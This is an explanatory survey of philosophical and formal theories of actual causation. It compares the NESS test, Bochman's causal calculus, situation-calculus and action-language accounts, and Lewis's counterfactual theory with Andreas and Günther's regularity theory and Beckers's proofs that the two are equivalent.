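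Bochman accepts the result about the assassin's restraint, and finds it surprising that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition does not give the same result. That definition does count the restraint as a cause if we add a variable for whether the victim drinks the coffee that the assassin poisoned. It is odd for the verdict to depend on such a detail. That is a reason to want a stable verdict, but it doesn't show that the restraint is a cause.

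The objection about Dependence is harder to answer. Wright tells courts they can stop once conduct passes the but-for test, and the second flip passes it. The second flip also satisfies his definition of causal sufficiency if we look at one law at a time. The law about matching switches has two conditions, and the first flip alone does not satisfy both. Bochman treats the first flip as sufficient only because Cut allows the first flip to supply the other condition.

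Zhang, who had helped to devise the NR3 condition, illustrates the problem with a thesis that passes if and only if two professors approve it. The second professor always copies the first. Both approve the thesis, and it passes. By Bochman's definition the second professor's approval is not a cause, although the thesis could not have passed without it. The mistake comes from Cut, which makes these two sets of rules equivalent:

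P ⇒ Q and P ⇒ R

P ⇒ Q and P ∧ Q ⇒ R

Here P and Q are the two approvals, and R means that the thesis passes. The two sets give different results under intervention. If someone persuades the second professor to vote no, the thesis passes under the first set of rules and fails under the second. The electric shock example loses information in the same way. In the calculus, the rule A ∧ ¬B ⇒ ¬S is redundant, because A ⇒ B gives A ∧ ¬B contradictory consequences, from which anything follows. Yet this rule specifies what would happen if somebody held the second switch in place.

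The case of the gang leader and his obedient follower shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose first that either shot would have been fatal. The follower's shot yields the death by itself, so it counts as a cause, a verdict the modified Halpern–Pearl definition failed to give. Now suppose the victim was stronger and it took both shots to kill him. The leader's decision brings about the follower's shot, so the decision yields the death by Cut, and the follower's shot becomes redundant. On Bochman's account, therefore, the follower was a cause of the death when one shot was enough but not when both were needed, a result that courts seem unlikely to accept.

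Zhang recommends giving up Cut and keeping Or. The causal calculus makes such changes easy, and Zhang considers this one of its advantages over regularity theories that use classical logic. But without Cut, rules do not form chains, so only direct causes would pass the test. We could recover remote causes by linking direct ones together, as Beckers does, but then the potassium salts would again be a cause of the ignition.

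### Actions in order

Structural equations and Bochman's rules represent time only if the modeller adds variables for it. Other formal languages have time built in, and this changes how they treat preemption.

Khan and Soutchanski (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, use the situation calculus, in which a history is a sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions and changes certain facts, and a fact that no action changes stays as it was. To find the causes of an effect, we work backwards:

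1. Find the action that last made the effect true, so that it remained true until the end of the history.
2. Work out what had to be true just before that action, both for the action to be possible and for it to have this result.
3. Find the action that last made *this* true, and repeat until no earlier action is relevant.

Their main example is a car that two hackers attack. One can break into it over the air if its software lacks the latest security patch, and the other can do so by intercepting the key signal if the car is at the same intersection. The history is as follows:

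| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first hacker takes over the car over the air. |
| 2 | The owner recovers the car. |
| 3 | The owner installs a security patch. |
| 4 | The owner drives to the second hacker's intersection. |
| 5 | The second hacker takes over the car through the key signal. |
| 6 | The second hacker erases the patch. |
| 7 | The first hacker attacks again over the air. |

At the end the car is under a hacker's control. Step 5 was the last action to bring this about, and it was possible only because of step 4, so these two actions are the causes. Step 1 is not a cause because step 2 undid its effect, and neither is step 7, because the car was already hacked. The but-for test gives the same result for this history, since without step 5 nobody could have erased the patch, and the first hacker's second attack would have been impossible. But if the owner had never installed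 the patch, that attack would have succeeded even without step 5, so the but-for test would no longer identify step 5 as a cause. The new definition would still count steps 4 and 5, the drive and the key-signal attack, as the causes.

Khan and Soutchanski use this account to interpret Mackie's formula (A ∧ X) ∨ Y. A is the action that produced the effect, X is the circumstances in which it did so, and Y covers later actions that would have produced the effect if A had not. Many conditions may fit the formula, and the order of events determines which one is right. Someone modelling the two rock-throwers can therefore use the same rule for Suzy's rock and Billy's, because the order of the hits is given in the history.

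However, the restriction to one action at a time is a serious limitation. Khan and Soutchanski prove that each history contains only one chain of causes for a given effect, so their account cannot describe two fires that reach a house together. If the seven polluters discharge their waste one after another, the first five are causes and the last two are not, which is plausible if the first five had already ruined the river. But the account cannot represent seven simultaneous discharges. It also allows only actions to be causes, so it cannot be used to determine whether a company's failure to repair a car's brakes caused an accident.

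The situation calculus can express more than Bochman's rules, which relate simple statements. For example, Khan and Soutchanski can ask what caused it to be true that *some* car was hacked, without listing the cars.

### Simultaneous events

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) want to build a program that checks an artificial agent's decisions against moral rules. To do this, the program must determine what the agent's actions caused. The action language in their paper, *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, allows several events to happen at once. Some events are actions that an agent chooses, and others happen automatically as soon as certain conditions hold.

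An event is a *direct NESS-cause* of a fact if the fact was false just before the event, the event made it true, and it stayed true until the time we are asking about. If an effect needs several facts together, the direct causes of each fact count as causes of the effect. If more than one sufficient set of facts is present, the direct causes of every set count. To find remote causes, we ask what triggered the events we have already found. Beckers's definition also builds remote causes by chaining direct ones.

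In the main example, a speaker factory and a medicine factory both send wastewater into a lake. The plant that normally treats the medicine factory's wastewater is broken. Either factory's discharge is enough to raise the pollution above the threshold at which the village downstream loses its drinking water. If the speaker factory starts first, it raises the pollution above the threshold and the medicine factory's later discharge changes nothing relevant, so only the speaker factory is a cause. If both start at the same time, both are causes. The but-for test counts neither factory as a cause in either case.

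Sarmiento and colleagues also use a circuit to criticise a definition that Batusov and Soutchanski proposed in 2018. Three switches in parallel connect a power source to a person strapped to electrodes:

1. At the start, switch 1 is closed, the other two are open and the power is off.
2. Someone opens switch 1 while someone else closes switch 2.
3. Someone closes switch 3 while someone else turns on the power, and the person receives a shock.

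Under the new definition, closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the power are all causes. According to Sarmiento and colleagues, under the earlier definition the shock is due partly to switch 1, which was open when the current flowed. This seems to be because the earlier definition is based on whatever first made it true that *at least one* switch was closed, which had been true from the start. The new definition treats each set of facts that would let the current flow separately. The criticism also matters for Khan and Soutchanski, who prove that their own definition is equivalent to the earlier one.

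One could argue that switch 2 should have priority because it closed before switch 3. Sarmiento and colleagues rejected this argument because they thought it confuses causation with responsibility, which Wright had tried to keep apart. They also translated the definition into a logic program and proved that the program identifies an event as a cause exactly when the definition does.

Defining causes as events that change something leaves out prevention. A hiker who ducks to avoid a boulder is unhurt both before and after ducking, so under this definition ducking is not a direct cause of the hiker's safety. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a separate relation for events that prevent others. They expect it to be far more complex than causing a fact to be false, but consider it indispensable for moral judgement, since an agent that could have prevented a harm and did not may be to blame.

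## Whether regularity accounts differ from counterfactual accounts

The NESS test checks for a set of facts that was sufficient for the effect, while the but-for test checks whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Philosophers have mostly treated the two approaches as rivals since Lewis argued in *Causation* (1973) against regularity theories and proposed a counterfactual theory instead. Recent proofs suggest that the approaches are more closely related than either side had thought.

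### Lewis's case against regularity theories

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*, Hume defined a cause in terms of regularity, then added that, "in other words", if the cause had not existed, the effect never would have. Lewis pointed out that these are two different definitions.

To show what was wrong with Hume's regularity definition, Lewis wrote out a typical modern version. One event, c, caused another, e, if both occurred and there are some true laws and some particular facts such that:

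1. the laws and the facts together imply that if c occurred, e did;
2. the laws and the facts do not by themselves imply that e occurred;
3. the facts without the laws do not imply that if c occurred, e did.

The second clause makes c non-redundant, and the third makes the laws non-redundant. This is close to the three-clause version of Mackie's theory. Lewis objected that it admits three kinds of false cause: effects of e, side effects of e's real cause (such as the falling barometer), and backups that never operated. He had no proof that regularity theories were beyond repair, but he thought "the prospects look dark".

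On Lewis's own theory, c is a cause of e if a chain of events leads from c to e and no event after c in the chain would have happened without the one before it. In the example of the two assassins, the bullet's flight depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then B has decided not to fire. A's taking aim is therefore a cause of the death.

The counterfactual theory also has to explain why the barometer's fall did not cause the storm. Lewis argued that the storm would have come even if the barometer had not fallen. On his view, a counterfactual is about the possible situations most like the actual one, and a faulty barometer is a smaller departure from actuality than different weather. He therefore held that if the barometer had not fallen, it would have been faulty, and rejected the argument that the pressure would not have dropped and so there would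 have been no storm.

Lewis could also explain why regularity theories "work as well as they do". Suppose that c passes the regularity test, and that the laws and facts also imply that if c did not occur, e did not. If those laws and facts would still have held without c, then e would not have occurred without c. Mackie had the same kind of argument in mind when he said that regularities support counterfactual claims.

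The argument fails for the two fires in *Kingston*. If the facts leave out the second fire, they do not imply that the property would have survived without the first, and if they include it, they imply that the property burned anyway. Lewis declined to use such cases as tests, so he could regard the regularity theory as nearly correct. He also mentioned an advantage of counterfactual theories that does not depend on hard cases, which is that they allow undetermined events to have causes, as with Mackie's second slot machine.

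### Removing facts and restoring the cause

In the second of their 2024 papers, Andreas and Günther start from Lewis's sample analysis and repair it. Their laws resemble structural equations, with a direction that they take as given. To find out whether C caused E:

1. Start with the laws and all the facts of the case.
2. Remove facts until the laws and the remaining facts no longer guarantee E, but remove no more than necessary.
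3. Add C, and work out what follows from it in the direction from causes to effects.
4. If E is guaranteed again, C passes, provided that the removed facts were unusual.

The prince and the sultan's mother show how this works. The prince throws (P), his ball strikes the jar (Q) and the jar breaks (J). The mother had resolved to throw if he did not (R), so she does not throw (¬M). The laws are

Q = P

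M = R ∧ ¬P

J = Q ∨ M.

We have to remove P, Q and J, since each guarantees a broken jar. We also have to remove R, because once the mother's resolution is in place, the jar breaks whether or not the prince throws. That leaves only the fact that the mother did not throw. If we add P, the broken jar follows through Q, so the prince's throw was a cause. If we add R instead, the broken jar does not follow, because R leads to J only through the mother's throw, and we have kept the fact that she did not throw.

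Without the restriction to forward reasoning, we could infer from her resolution and her not throwing that the prince must have thrown, and so that the jar broke. Andreas and Günther block this inference by dropping the equation for any fact that we keep or add. They never set a variable to a value it did not have, which is one of their reasons for saying that the theory is not counterfactual.

We may also ignore some of the laws, but not the law for anything downstream of the candidate cause. This solves the problem of the boulder and the hiker. The hiker ducks exactly when a boulder comes, so the laws alone guarantee that the hiker is unhurt. Removing facts cannot change that, so the boulder is not a cause. When we test the ducking, we can ignore the law that makes the hiker duck. The fact that a boulder came then doesn't determine whether the hiker is hurt. Adding the fact that the hiker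 ducked guarantees that the hiker is unhurt, so the ducking was a cause.

Baumgartner's theory gives the wrong answer about the ducking, and the chained NESS test gives the wrong answer about the boulder. Unlike Counterfactual NESS, the new theory also gives the right answers when two boulders come at once. It counts the gang leader's obedient follower as a cause of the death, whether one shot was enough or both were needed.

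### An antidote without any poison

These verdicts did not depend on the requirement that the removed facts be unusual. Andreas and Günther need it for cases that philosophers call *bogus prevention*. For example, an assassin decides not to poison a woman's coffee, but her bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and she survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause her survival, since there was no poison for it to counteract.

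Compare it with two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment, when either bullet would have been fatal:

death = first shot ∨ second shot

survival = antidote ∨ no poison

The equations have the same form, and in each case both conditions on the right are true. If a theory uses only equations and values, and counts each shot as a cause, as the NESS test does, it must therefore count the antidote too. This is the main reason Andreas and Günther's first 2024 paper goes beyond the structure of the model.

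They solve this by requiring the cause to be more *deviant* than its opposite, and requiring the same of any other fact we remove, unless that fact lies upstream or downstream of the cause. An event is normally more deviant than its absence, but an absence is more deviant if it violates an applicable norm. To test whether the antidote is a cause, we have to remove the fact that there was no poison. Coffee normally contains no poison, so that fact is not deviant and the antidote does not count as a cause. To test one soldier's shot, we have to remove the other's, which is deviant, so both shots count as causes.

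The first version of this requirement was too narrow because it covered only the cause and any facts that no law in the model determines. Suppose the assassin's mentor tells him not to use poison, and he always obeys. A law in the model now determines the absence of poison, so the requirement no longer covers it, and the antidote again counts as a cause. The second paper corrects this problem.

The requirement also limits which omissions are causes. If a neighbour promised to water your plant and did not, her omission helped to cause its death. Vladimir Putin did not water it either, but he had no obligation to, so his omission was not a cause. The plant would have lived if he had watered it, so on this theory an omission can pass the but-for test without being a cause.

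These verdicts fit ordinary speech, but they make causation depend partly on norms. Baumgartner would rather count the antidote as a cause than accept this. Wright has a similar reason to resist it, because he separates causation from responsibility. He could say that Putin's omission was one of countless conditions of the plant's death, and that nobody holds Putin responsible because Putin had no duty to water it.

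The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer proposed improving the model instead. If we add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison, bogus prevention no longer has the same structure as overdetermination. Andreas and Günther reply that some other case might have the simple structure, with no such step to add. That is possible, but for actual antidotes the extra variable seems the better solution. It explains why the antidote had no effect, much as Wright explained why the poison in Mary's tea had none.

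### Switches and backups

Andreas and Günther's other pair of cases is a railway switch and preemption. Most philosophers think that an engineer who flips the switch does not cause the train to arrive, since both tracks lead to the same station. But in the preemption case, the prince's throw did cause the jar to break, although the jar would have broken without it.

The jar and switch models differ only in the mother's resolution. If we delete it from the equations for the jar, so that she throws whenever the prince does not, we get the equations for the switch. In the switch model, the laws alone guarantee the arrival, as they guaranteed the hiker's safety, so flipping the switch cannot pass the test. In the jar model, the outcome is undetermined without the mother's resolution.

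Halpern suggested a more detailed model of the switch, which includes whether each track is clear. Let A be flipping the switch, X the right-hand track's being clear and Z the left-hand track's being clear. The train arrives (E) if

E = (A ∧ X) ∨ (¬A ∧ Z).

This is also the equation for the crime that Smith and Jones committed while their boss had others in reserve. If we keep X and remove Z, adding A guarantees E, so flipping the switch now counts as a cause on structure alone. The deviancy requirement reverses this verdict, because a clear track is not unusual. Smith and Jones's act still counts as a cause, because the boss's criminal arrangements are deviant. Unfortunately, those arrangements also count as a cause in this small model, as they did in Beckers's version of the NESS test.

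Beckers (2026) argues in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* that Andreas and Günther have treated these cases inconsistently. They have published seven definitions of actual causation since 2020, and in several of the papers they criticise rival theories for failing to distinguish switches from preemption. In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) handled the different switch models by structure alone and, according to Beckers, objected to Halpern's use of normality. In their later papers, they rely on deviancy for some of the same models.

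Beckers shows why the change matters by turning the trainee assassin into a trainee surgeon, whose supervisor is ready to operate if she loses her nerve. She operates and the patient lives. The structure is the same as in the assassination, and it seems just as clear that the trainee caused the outcome. But a supervising doctor is supposed to be ready to step in, so the supervisor's readiness is not deviant, and the recent definitions imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient to survive.

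This objection is stronger than the charge of inconsistency, since philosophers are entitled to change their minds. The problem may arise even without a supervisor. The requirement applies to the cause itself, and a surgeon who is obliged to operate would violate a norm by not operating. Read literally, the definition implies that a surgeon who does her duty never causes a patient to survive.

Andreas and Günther were already revising the requirement before Beckers's paper appeared. Günther's talk abstract *Refined Deviancy for Factual Difference-Making* (2025) distinguishes an inferential notion of deviancy from a weaker one. Their earlier definitions had different problems. One from 2021 can count c as a cause of e even when no causal path leads from c to e, as counterexamples in *What Does it Take to Make a Difference* (2025) show.

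### Three definitions with the same verdicts

In 2025 Andreas and Günther proposed what looked like an alternative to both regularity and counterfactual theories, in which a cause is a *factual difference-maker*. We start from a description that leaves open whether C and E occurred, suppose that C did occur, and see whether E follows. They argued that this test gives better verdicts than asking what would have happened without C.

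Beckers proves that it gives exactly the same verdicts as their regularity theory, and that one can also rewrite it as a counterfactual theory. All three versions keep as many facts as possible, add C, and apply the same requirements about laws and deviancy. They differ only in what must be true before we add C:

| Version | Condition on the facts we keep |
|---|---|
| Regularity | They do not guarantee E. |
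| Factual difference-making | They leave both C and E open. |
| Counterfactual | They do not guarantee E when we suppose that C was absent. |

The proof that the regularity and factual versions agree is short:

1. The facts we keep are all true, so they cannot imply that C or E was absent. They leave both open as long as they guarantee neither.
2. Adding C to these facts guarantees E, since all the versions require this.
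3. If the facts guaranteed C, they would therefore guarantee E as well.
4. So if they do not guarantee E, they do not guarantee C either, and both are open.

For the counterfactual version, we can ignore the equation that determines C, because Ackermans (2025), in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*, had proved that this does not affect the verdict. The rest of the proof is as follows:

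1. If the facts guarantee E, they still do so when we add the supposition that C was absent.
2. Now suppose that they guarantee E when C is absent. They also guarantee E when C is present, by the requirement that all the versions share.
3. C is either present or absent, so the facts guarantee E without any information about C.
4. The facts therefore guarantee E exactly when they guarantee it on the supposition that C was absent.

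Despite these results, the regularity theory still differs from the but-for test, as the case of the two soldiers shows. To test the first shot under the regularity theory, we remove both shots from the description. If we then suppose that the first soldier did not fire, the prisoner's death is left open, because the description no longer includes the second soldier's shot, so the first shot passes. It fails the but-for test, which keeps the second soldier's shot in the description, because the prisoner would have died anyway.

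The tests differ in this case because they keep different facts. Once we leave the second shot out, the result is the same whether we suppose the first shot absent or also leave open whether it was fired. The proof therefore doesn't eliminate Wright's distinction between strong and weak necessity, and the two tests still give different results in *Kingston*.

Beckers still has grounds for calling his version counterfactual. It depends on what follows if the cause did not occur, whereas Andreas and Günther said their regularity theory does not. Apart from its deviancy requirement, his version also counts every but-for cause as a cause, which they treat as another mark of a counterfactual theory. Halpern's theory has a similar requirement about normality and is generally classified as counterfactual.

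### Whether the explanations differ

Two definitions can apply to exactly the same cases and still differ in meaning. For example, having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties, even though a triangle has one exactly when it has the other. A defender of the regularity theory could similarly say that C caused E *because* C completed a sufficient set, and that the counterfactual condition is true only as a result.

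Beckers accepts the general point but gives three answers. First, the connection is much tighter than the one Lewis described between regularities and counterfactuals. Lewis needed extra assumptions, and his argument ran in only one direction. The new proof covers every model in Andreas and Günther's framework, and all the definitions use the same equations, facts and interventions. Second, Andreas and Günther had defended their approach by its verdicts, but those verdicts equally support a counterfactual theory that gives the same ones. Third, if the difference is about what explains what, Andreas and Günther need to say what it is and why it matters.

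The point about verdicts is convincing. The demand for an explanation is fair, but it does not show that no explanation exists. The difference may lie in what makes the equations true. A regularity theorist could say that an equation summarises what always happens, while a counterfactual theorist could say that it describes what would happen under various interventions. Ackermans observes that the definition of factual difference-making is compatible with either interpretation, so its success does not support one over the other. Andreas and Günther are not in a good position to argue for this difference in their second 2024 paper, because they take the direction of the laws as given to avoid the dilemma about reduction.

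Others had noticed parts of the equivalence before Beckers's paper. In a 2025 commentary, Brad Weslake remarked that the regularity and factual definitions consist of the "identical formal theory", though Beckers notes that Weslake did not prove this. Ackermans proved that factual difference-making is equivalent to a partly counterfactual theory. He also constructed a fully counterfactual theory that agrees with factual difference-making on all the examples Andreas and Günther discuss.

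Ackermans could find disagreements only in complicated models. A lamp with three switches, A, B and C, illustrates one of these models. If C is up, the lamp is lit when A and B are in the same position. If C is down, the lamp is lit when at least one of A and B is up. In this example, all three switches are up, so the lamp is lit.

- On Ackermans's fully counterfactual theory, we look for a situation in which C is down and the lamp is out. In the only such situation, A and B are down too. If we now put C up, A and B match and the lamp lights, so C is a cause.
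- On the factual theory, we keep as many facts as we can without guaranteeing that the lamp is lit. We can keep either A's being up or B's being up, but not both. Adding C then guarantees nothing, because the other switch might be down, so C is not a cause.

Ackermans has no clear intuition about which answer is right, and it is hard to imagine that many people do.

He also argues that counterfactual reasoning is more natural. People can easily imagine that Suzy did not throw her rock, whereas he thinks it is very difficult to imagine her neither throwing nor not throwing. But regularity theorists don't need anyone to imagine that. They can leave something out of a description, as Wright does with two of the seven polluters, and there is nothing strange about doing so.

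Andreas and Günther (2025) argue in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that counterfactual theories have moved away from their core idea in response to counterexamples. They could say the same of Beckers's version, since it deletes interfering facts before applying its counterfactual test. But the dispute would then be about what counts as a counterfactual theory. Günther's February curriculum vitae (2026) lists a reply to the 2025 commentaries as forthcoming.

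The publisher describes Andreas and Günther's *From Reasons to Causes* (2026) as offering a reductive theory in which an effect must be inferable from its cause after we suspend judgement on both. This requirement resembles factual difference-making. According to the same description, each step on the path must also genuinely depend on the cause. Beckers's proof does not automatically apply to a definition with this additional condition.

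### What the equivalence means for the NESS test

The proofs are about Andreas and Günther's definition, which is not the NESS test. The table compares it with the two definitions that Beckers developed from Wright's. It shows whether each counts the candidate as a cause, using Andreas and Günther's model of the boulder, which has separate variables for the boulder's coming loose and its rolling towards the hiker:

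| Candidate cause | Effect | Chained NESS | Counterfactual NESS | Andreas and Günther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boulder's coming loose | The hiker is unhurt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flipping the switch | The train arrives | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suzy's not throwing | The bottle shatters | Yes | No | No |
| The antidote | The woman survives | Yes | Yes | No |

But the reasoning in Beckers's second proof does apply to a single step of the NESS test. Suppose that C and some other facts W are sufficient for E by the equation for E, and that W alone is not. Then W together with the *absence* of C is not sufficient either, because otherwise W would be sufficient whether or not C was present. This holds for every direct NESS cause, so for a single step a defender of the test can require either that W alone is insufficient or that W together with the absence of C is insufficient.

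The two formulations can give different results when causes form chains. Each step from the boulder to the hiker's safety satisfies both, but over the whole chain, the absence of the boulder would also have been enough for the hiker to be safe. Beckers notes that Andreas and Günther's definition excludes such cases, which places it between pure regularity and pure counterfactual accounts, much like his own Counterfactual NESS.

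The proof also does not apply to Bochman's version of the NESS test, even for a single step. The proof relies on reasoning by cases, which concludes that the effect follows because it follows both if C is present and if C is absent. Bochman's version does not allow this reasoning. If there is one law for each track, sending the train to the right is a cause of its arrival by Bochman's test. By the counterfactual formulation it is not a cause, because sending the train to the left would have completed the other law.

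Whether regularity and counterfactual accounts differ therefore depends partly on what a law is. If a law only states which outcomes go with which conditions, we can combine the two laws into one function, on which the train arrives whichever way the engineer sends it, so the direction is redundant. If each law describes a separate mechanism, as Wright's causal laws seem to, it matters which mechanism operated, and this is a separate question from what would have happened otherwise.
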